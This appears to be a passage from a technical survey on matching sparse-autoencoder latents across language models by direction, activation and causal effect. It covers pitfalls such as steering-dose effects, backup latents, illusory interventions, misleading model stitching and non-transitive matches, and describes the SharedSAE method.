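In a task where the prompt assigns labels to groups of words, removing nine pointer-like latents from a TopK SAE still cut accuracy from 100 to 18 per cent. Removing equally active sets of other latents left accuracy at 94 per cent on average. A copying latent's effects should vary with the prompt, because its function is to affect "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

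Many latents fitted none of the study's categories, and its cut-offs are strict, so the exact share of latents in each category could change under other definitions. The experiments also covered only one layer of one model. Still, given these results, it is risky to declare two latents the same just because both steer a few prompts in a similar way.

### Labels, doses and backups

A label based on the texts that activate a latent most strongly can fail to predict what the latent does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a latent in Gemma 2 2B whose top texts contained disclaimers about being an AI. When they steered against its direction on questions about the model's interests, disclaimers fell from 97 to 61 per cent of answers. The text stayed fluent, and the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 6 to 100 per cent, an effect that nothing in the label suggested.

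A similar latent in Qwen3-1.7B shows how much a latent's measured effect depends on the steering dose. The model gave disclaimers in 88 per cent of its answers without steering, 34 per cent at a dose of +500, none at +1,000 and 3 per cent at −1,000. A researcher who tested only −1,000 would conclude that the latent causes disclaimers, but testing only +500 would lead to the opposite conclusion. At +500 the model often wrote in a contemplative style instead, but only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition. A screen of 50 Qwen latents found no other clean switch between styles, so it isn't known how common such switches are.

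Other latents can also compensate for a missing one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three Qwen latents that they could suppress one at a time without damaging the model's recipes or repair instructions. When they suppressed all three together, 7 of 72 answers had placeholder codes where ingredients should be. Suppressing five other sets of three latents produced no placeholders in 360 answers, and random directions of similar strength produced them in 6 of 2,400. Part of the difference could still come from the strength of the intervention, because suppressing just one of the three latents more strongly produced a placeholder in 1 of 90 answers.

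If one model has backups for a feature and another doesn't, ablating the feature will have a small effect in the first and a large effect in the second, even if both represent it. Ablating groups of related latents would help detect this.

### Pathways the model does not normally use

An intervention can produce the expected output by the wrong route. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

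$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 .$$

Only the third unit passes information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1 and we copy the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ from a run with input 3. The hidden vector changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(2, 1, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 + 1 = 3$. This is the output we would expect if the direction stored the input, but it arises because variation in the first unit has activated the second, which is never active in normal operation.

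Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs once. They used DAS to search for a direction that stores the order of the names. It\
 yielded a direction in the neuron activations of the layer-8 MLP, and intervening along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47 per cent. But copying the activations of all the neurons in that layer slightly increased the preference. The layer's output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on later layers. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13 per cent.

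This is a serious problem for transferred directions too. If a vector from one model steers another, the second model's later layers respond to it but may never use that direction on ordinary text. Keeping the steering strength within its natural range doesn't prevent this. In the three-unit network, the component along the copied direction has a normal value, but the full vector never occurs.

The objection doesn't rule out every such intervention. DAS found a direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream that reversed the model's preference, and copying the whole stream also reversed it. Experiments on the model's attention heads supported the same explanation. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream, where most SAEs for language models operate, less prone to the illusion. They also acknowledge that the distinction in their three-unit network is somewhat artificial, because rotating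 the hidden layer makes the misleading direction the genuine one. In a real transformer, an equivalent rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

### Stitching networks that use different information

Successful stitching can also give a false match. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one image network to recognize plain colors and another to recognize greyscale handwritten digits. They assigned each color to a digit and trained a linear stitch between the two networks. The combined network labeled the color images with 100 per cent accuracy, although the images contained no digits. The digit network's accuracy on digits was 99 per cent.

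Smith and colleagues also connected a network trained on ordinary photographs to the final layer of one trained on birdsong. The stitched network assigned ten classes of photograph to ten bird species with 88 per cent accuracy, while the birdsong network scored 78 per cent on its own task. Random vectors also worked if they formed one cluster per class, but accuracy fell when the researchers spread the clusters out so that they overlapped. They conclude that stitching succeeds largely because the activations are well clustered, regardless of what the clusters represent.

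This is unsurprising, because general linear maps are flexible and a task with only ten classes puts few constraints on them. Chen and colleagues' maps had less freedom because they had to predict whole activation vectors over a large, varied body of text. Some pairs of networks cannot be stitched even with few constraints, but a failure is hard to interpret because a better map might exist.

Grant's method, which uses interchange interventions, answers part of the objection. Stitching replaces the whole vector, so it can rely on information that the first network does not use, and it needs only one suitable vector for each output. An interchange intervention keeps the rest of the second model's vector and has to work in both directions. In recurrent networks trained to count, stitching was nearly perfect with a map of rank 2, while interchange needed about four dimensions. Random clusters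 would fail the interchange test because they have no network in which to test swaps. But if color and shape always agree in the data, a color network and a shape network could still pass, since each has a subspace that determines the class.

Testing the networks on inputs where the two cues disagree would distinguish them. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) likewise traces the false matches to differences in what each network ignores, which standard stitching doesn't account for. It finds that matching outputs is too lenient and matching activations at the stitch is too strict. It proposes training the stitch so that the second network's later layers also behave as they normally do.

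### Limits on the map

The most general objection is that the map can be too flexible. DAS uses a rotation, but the theory behind it allows any invertible function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any such function is allowed, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always give different activation vectors and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation vector that leads to it.

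The reason is that a flexible enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. Since every input has its own vector, the map can identify the input, compute whatever variable the algorithm calls for and, after a swap, choose a vector that makes the network give the required output. How the network itself solves the task then doesn't matter. An unrestricted map between two language models could do the same.

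The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They used the same name task as Makelov and colleagues and a simple algorithm that detects the order of the names. The maps reached almost perfect interchange accuracy on new examples, even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear maps, accuracy on the largest model rose as the model learned the task and approached 100 per cent only at the end of training.

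So a claim that two features have the same causal effect means little without a limit on the map. The usual choice is a rotation or a linear map, and the results on Pythia suggest that such a map can distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. But it will miss features that a model encodes nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers can at least report the accuracy of increasingly flexible maps on both the trained model and a model with random weights.

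## How the three criteria relate

Latents that match by one criterion often match by the others, but three constructed cases show that no criterion implies another, with a partial exception for ablation.

### Equal directions, activations or effects

Suppose model A represents "dog" along the axis $e_1$ and "French" along a perpendicular axis $e_2$. Model B has the two axes swapped and its weights changed to match, so both models give the same outputs. An SAE on either model can reconstruct every vector exactly with the atoms $e_1$ and $e_2$.

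A's "dog" latent and B's "French" latent match by direction, with a cosine of 1, although they are active on different tokens and have different effects. The two "dog" latents match perfectly by activation and by effect, but their directions have a cosine of 0. So a match by direction doesn't imply a match by activation or by effect, and neither of those implies a match by direction.

A map fitted between the models would swap the axes back and correct the pairing. But comparing directions and comparing activations can also give different results when both SAEs come from the same model and no map is needed. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, even with exact reconstruction, two latents can have a cosine of 0 and identical activations, or have a cosine of 1 and never be active together, as with Nelson and colleagues' two encoders for one dictionary.

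Activations can agree while effects differ. Copy a model, and in the copy replace every later matrix $W$ that reads from the residual stream with $W(I - dd^\top)$, where $d$ is a latent's direction. This deletes the weights that read the feature. An SAE trained before those layers receives the same vectors in both models, so its atoms and codes are identical. Removing the latent changes the original model's output but not the copy's. (If the model normalizes its vectors, the component along $d$ still affects their length, so the copy must also remove it before normalization.)

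In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) use a similar construction, adding hidden neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. They also changed a trained digit classifier's hidden activations on 1,024 images so that the activations, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The classifier's predicted labels on the training set stayed the same.

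Such freedom may be less common in networks that become robust during training. For two-layer linear networks, Braun and colleagues proved that robustness to small random changes in the weights rules out arbitrary representations, but that neither good generalization nor robustness to noisy inputs does.

Two latents can also have the same effect when steered but activate on different text. Suppose a latent in one model is active on text about Paris and a latent in another is active on recipes, but adding either direction raises the logit of "French" by the same amount and changes nothing else. The latents match under steering but not under ablation, because the recipe latent is already off on a token about Paris, so removing it there does nothing.

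Suvorikova and colleagues' analysis shows why steering is necessary here. Treat the later layers as a fixed matrix $J$ from activation vectors to logits. Removing latent $j$, with activation $h_j$, then changes the logits by $-h_j\,Jd_j$. The similarity between two latents' ablation effects, averaged over text, is

$$s_{\text{ablation}} = r_{jk}\,\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k) .$$

Here $r_{jk}$ is the similarity of the activations (their average product, scaled to be 1 when the activations are identical), and the cosine compares the effects of steering. Since a cosine is at most 1, ablation effects can't be more similar than activations. The same algebra works for two models that share a vocabulary if each has its own $J$.

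With linear later layers, a close match by ablation therefore implies a close match by activation. In a real model, $J$ changes with the context, and the bound gives more weight to tokens where the latents strongly affect the output. Two latents could then match by ablation because they agree on those tokens, even if they are active on different tokens elsewhere.

### Disagreements in trained networks

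*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares directional match with causal effect for 22 features whose directions were known. For each feature, the study took the best-matching atom in a good SAE and in a bad one, ablated it, and measured how specifically this affected the feature. Across both SAEs, the cosine between atom and feature had a correlation of 0.657 with the logarithm of this specificity, so atoms that matched better by direction usually matched better causally.

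The exceptions were severe in the bad SAE, where 17 of the 22 matched atoms never became active when their feature was present alone. One of these atoms had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its feature, above the study's cutoff for successful recovery.

A single latent's activations and effects can also differ. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and multiplied each latent's direction by the unembedding matrix to find the 20 tokens it most directly promotes. The *input score* is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on this list. The *output score* is how much strongly amplifying the latent on a neutral prompt raises the probability, adjusted for rank, of the best-ranked token on the list.

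Most latents did not have both a high input score and a high output score. A latent in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write about hair. Matching two latents by the texts that activate them is therefore a poor way to choose one for steering.

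Similar discrepancies appear when researchers compare whole representations. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) studied 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The models' representations were most alike on problems where reasoning failed, and the similarity collapsed during answer generation. The models also shared information that they did not causally use.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that, for three fixed families of predictors, as the similarity between two representations approached 1, so did the probability that they performed almost equally well on a task. This seems to conflict with the argument above, but the result concerns what a permitted predictor can extract from a representation. A predictor could still extract the feature perfectly from the copied model with deleted weights, although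 the model itself does not use it.

### Why matches do not chain

Even with a single criterion, matching is not transitive. If latent A matches B and B matches C, A and C may have nothing in common. The post *when is correlation transitive*, on the forum LessWrong, gives the exact limit. If A and B have correlation $a$, and B and C have correlation $b$, then

$$\rho(A, C) \ge ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} ,$$

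and some choice of A, B and C reaches this minimum. The same bound holds for cosines. When $a = b = 0.7$, it is $0.49 - 0.51 = -0.02$. Geometrically, a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45.6 degrees, so two such steps in the same direction make an angle of 91 degrees.

This can happen with ordinary latents. When French and Spanish each make up 1 per cent of the text, a latent active on both languages correlates at 0.70 with a latent for either language, but the French and Spanish latents correlate at −0.01 with each other.

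The typical case is better than the worst case but still falls below the 0.7 cutoff. If the directions are otherwise random, the expected cosine between A and C is $0.7^2 = 0.49$, and in 768 dimensions nearly all cases are close to that value. To guarantee that A and C match at 0.7, both links need a cosine of at least 0.92.

Dubrovskiy (2022), in *Quasi-triangle inequality for absolute correlation distance*, proves a weaker form of transitivity that ignores signs. If distance is 1 minus the absolute correlation, the distance from A to C is at most twice the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C. If the absolute correlations between A and B and between B and C are both 0.7, this limit is 1.2, which adds no constraint because the distance can't exceed 1.

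Researchers who want to show that four models share a feature need to compare all six pairs of models. If they only match each model to the next, they can group unrelated latents.

### SharedSAE: one dictionary for four models

A dictionary shared by several models from the start avoids these chains. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one for Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, which come from different developers and have different tokenizers. They then tested whether the same latent behaves similarly in all four models.

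#### How the training works

The researchers first divide the text into short windows, such as "1989", that are the same for every tokenizer, and take each model's activation vector at the window's last token. The vectors come from a layer about 85 per cent of the way through each model.

Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but latent $i$ has the same number in all of them. If $a_m$ is the list of scores from model $m$'s encoder after ReLU, the four models together choose the set of active latents

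$$I = \text{TopK}_{128}\left(\sum_{m=1}^{4} \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\right)$$

from a dictionary of 32,768. Dividing by the length gives the models equal influence. Without this step, Gemma's much larger scores accounted for 93 per cent of the vote in an earlier version.

Each model keeps its own activation strengths for the chosen latents. Its decoder must rebuild its own activation vector from them, and must also rebuild it from each of the other models' codes after a change of scale. Writing $e$ for the squared error divided by the squared length of the target vector, the loss is

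$$\mathcal{L} = \frac14\sum_m e(x_m, \hat x_m) + \frac1{12}\sum_{m \ne m'} e(x_{m'}, \hat x_{m \to m'}) ,$$

plus a small term that revives dead latents. Here $\hat x_{m \to m'}$ is the reconstruction of model $m'$'s vector from model $m$'s code.

In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model's encoder selects the latents for all the models. This trains each encoder to work alone, so after training each can select its own 128 latents and researchers can compare the selections, which a crosscoder does not allow. With latents selected separately for each model, the shared SAE explained 80.3 per cent of the variance on average, compared with 83.1 per cent for SAEs trained separately on each model.

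#### What the models share

| Test | SharedSAE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Latents chosen by all four models on a token, out of 128 | 59.0 | About 3 by chance |
| Median correlation of a latent's activations between models | 0.785 | 0.428 for separate SAEs, best matches |
| Shared tokens among a latent's 50 most activating, median for two models | 31.5 | 13.5 for separate SAEs, best matches |
| Latents with the same label in all four models | 88 of 90 | – |
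| Correlation of input scores between models | 0.52 | – |
| Correlation of output scores between models | 0.48 | – |
| Overlap of the 30 tokens a latent most promotes, median | 0.19 | 0.00 for mismatched latents |

The activation results are strong. Two SAEs trained on Qwen3 from different seeds had a median best-match correlation of 0.770, so the shared latents agree between models about as well as ordinary latents agree between runs on one model. On Wikipedia, which was not in the SAE's training data, the median was still 0.72. The overlap among the 50 most activating tokens supports this result, although it depends on the sample. *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that such an overlap is unaffected by any change of scale that preserves the order of activations, but can fall as the amount of text grows.

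For the label test, Ognev and colleagues wrote a separate label for each model from the texts that most strongly activated the latent there, before comparing the four labels. They drew the 90 latents from candidates selected mostly for wide use and high correlation between models, so the sample was not random. Since a latent's top texts are largely the same across models, we would also expect similar labels, so the 88 matches add little independent evidence.

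In a broader sample of 100 latents, about 11 per cent of the latent-model pairs had a clear label, compared with 4 to 10 per cent for separate SAEs. Labels that were clear in at least one model had an average clarity of 0.85 out of 1 across all four models. A label that is clear in one model is therefore usually clear in the others, but most latents have no clear label.

The evidence for shared effects is weaker. It uses the input and output scores that Arad and colleagues defined, and a correlation near 0.5 leaves much of the variation unexplained. Even a perfect correlation of output scores would show only that a latent promotes its own tokens equally strongly in each model, not that the tokens are the same.

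The overlap of promoted tokens tests this directly. The overlap of 0.19 is low, but it is an underestimate because models can express one concept in different tokens. For example, a latent for geological strata promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the Chinese equivalent in Qwen.

Steering also gave mixed results. Ognev and colleagues steered with 12 labeled latents. At each latent's natural strength, steering raised the share of texts containing the labeled concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, while random latents had almost no effect. At twice that strength, a latent for geological strata worked in all four models, but one that detects month names did not work at any strength.

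Decoder directions can also be compared by their arrangement within each model, which avoids the rotation problem. A score based on canonical correlations was 0.34, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, so the arrangement is partly shared, but the agreement is much weaker than for activations.

#### Does training create the agreement?

One objection, which Ognev and colleagues acknowledge, is that training rewards the models for choosing the same latents and activating them with similar strength. In an earlier version, removing the loss for rebuilding other models' vectors lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. The joint choice of latents still encouraged agreement in that experiment, so the same objection applies to the remaining 0.70.

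Their main reply is to attach new models after training. They freeze the shared SAE and train only an encoder, a decoder and offsets for the new model, so the existing latents cannot adapt to it. In each of four experiments, they trained the dictionary on three models and attached the fourth. Averaged over the experiments, the median correlation was again 0.785, all four models selected 66 of the 128 latents in common, and the attached model's reconstruction was 98 per cent as good as its own SAE's.

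The method also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different type of attention in most layers, and for a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. The median correlations with the original models were 0.784 for Qwen and 0.786 for Llama.

This answers only half of the objection. The old latents are fixed, but the new encoder still learns to reproduce the old models' choices. In a more independent test, Ognev and colleagues fitted an ordinary linear map from Gemma's activation vectors to Qwen's and then applied Qwen's existing encoder. The map's training didn't reward agreement between latents, but the median correlation was still 0.722 and the models had 57.5 latents in common. Reconstruction was much worse, at 69 per cent of the quality of Gemma's own SAE.

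A linear map thus gives most of the agreement on Gemma, so the special training did not create that part. But the result shows only that Gemma's activations contain enough information to compute these latents. An SAE trained on Gemma alone might divide that information differently, and Gemma's later layers might not use it. Attaching a model with random weights would also help show how much of the agreement comes from the models receiving the same words.

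*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) maps four models into one space and trains a single SAE there. The SAE left 13 to 15 per cent of the variance unexplained for those models, and 10.6 per cent for an OLMo model added later without retraining the SAE. These figures describe reconstruction in the common space and don't include anything lost in mapping OLMo's activations into it.

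The shared dictionary is less informative about differences between models. A search found just 24 latents that respond in only one model. Joint training can hide exclusive features, as it does in crosscoders, so this small number is not good evidence that the models have few features of their own.

### Choosing a criterion

The right criterion depends on what a researcher wants to transfer from one model to another. A probe uses a direction, a label describes when a latent is active, and an intervention relies on the effects of changing the activations.

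| | Direction | Activation | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Decoder directions | The tokens on which latents are active, and how strongly | Changes in output after adding or removing latents |
| What it needs | Common axes, or a restricted map fitted and tested on different text | The same text in both models, with aligned tokens and examples that separate related concepts | Interventions of comparable strength in many contexts, and outputs that can be compared |
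| What it ignores | The latents' order and scale, the encoder and all later layers | The latents' order and scale, rotations of the residual stream and all later layers | Rotations of the residual stream and any information that later layers do not use |
| How it misses a match | The axes differ, or the SAEs divide a feature differently | One SAE splits the feature, or the feature is too rare in the sample | One model has backups, or the intervention has the wrong strength |
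| How it gives a false match | A flexible map forces an alignment, or a well-aligned latent is active on the wrong tokens | Two concepts always occur together in the sample, or both latents respond only to the same word | Steering activates a pathway the model does not normally use, or the latents respond to different inputs |
| What it supports carrying over | A probe, after a test on labeled examples in the new model | A label, for the kinds of text tested | An intervention, for the contexts and strengths tested |
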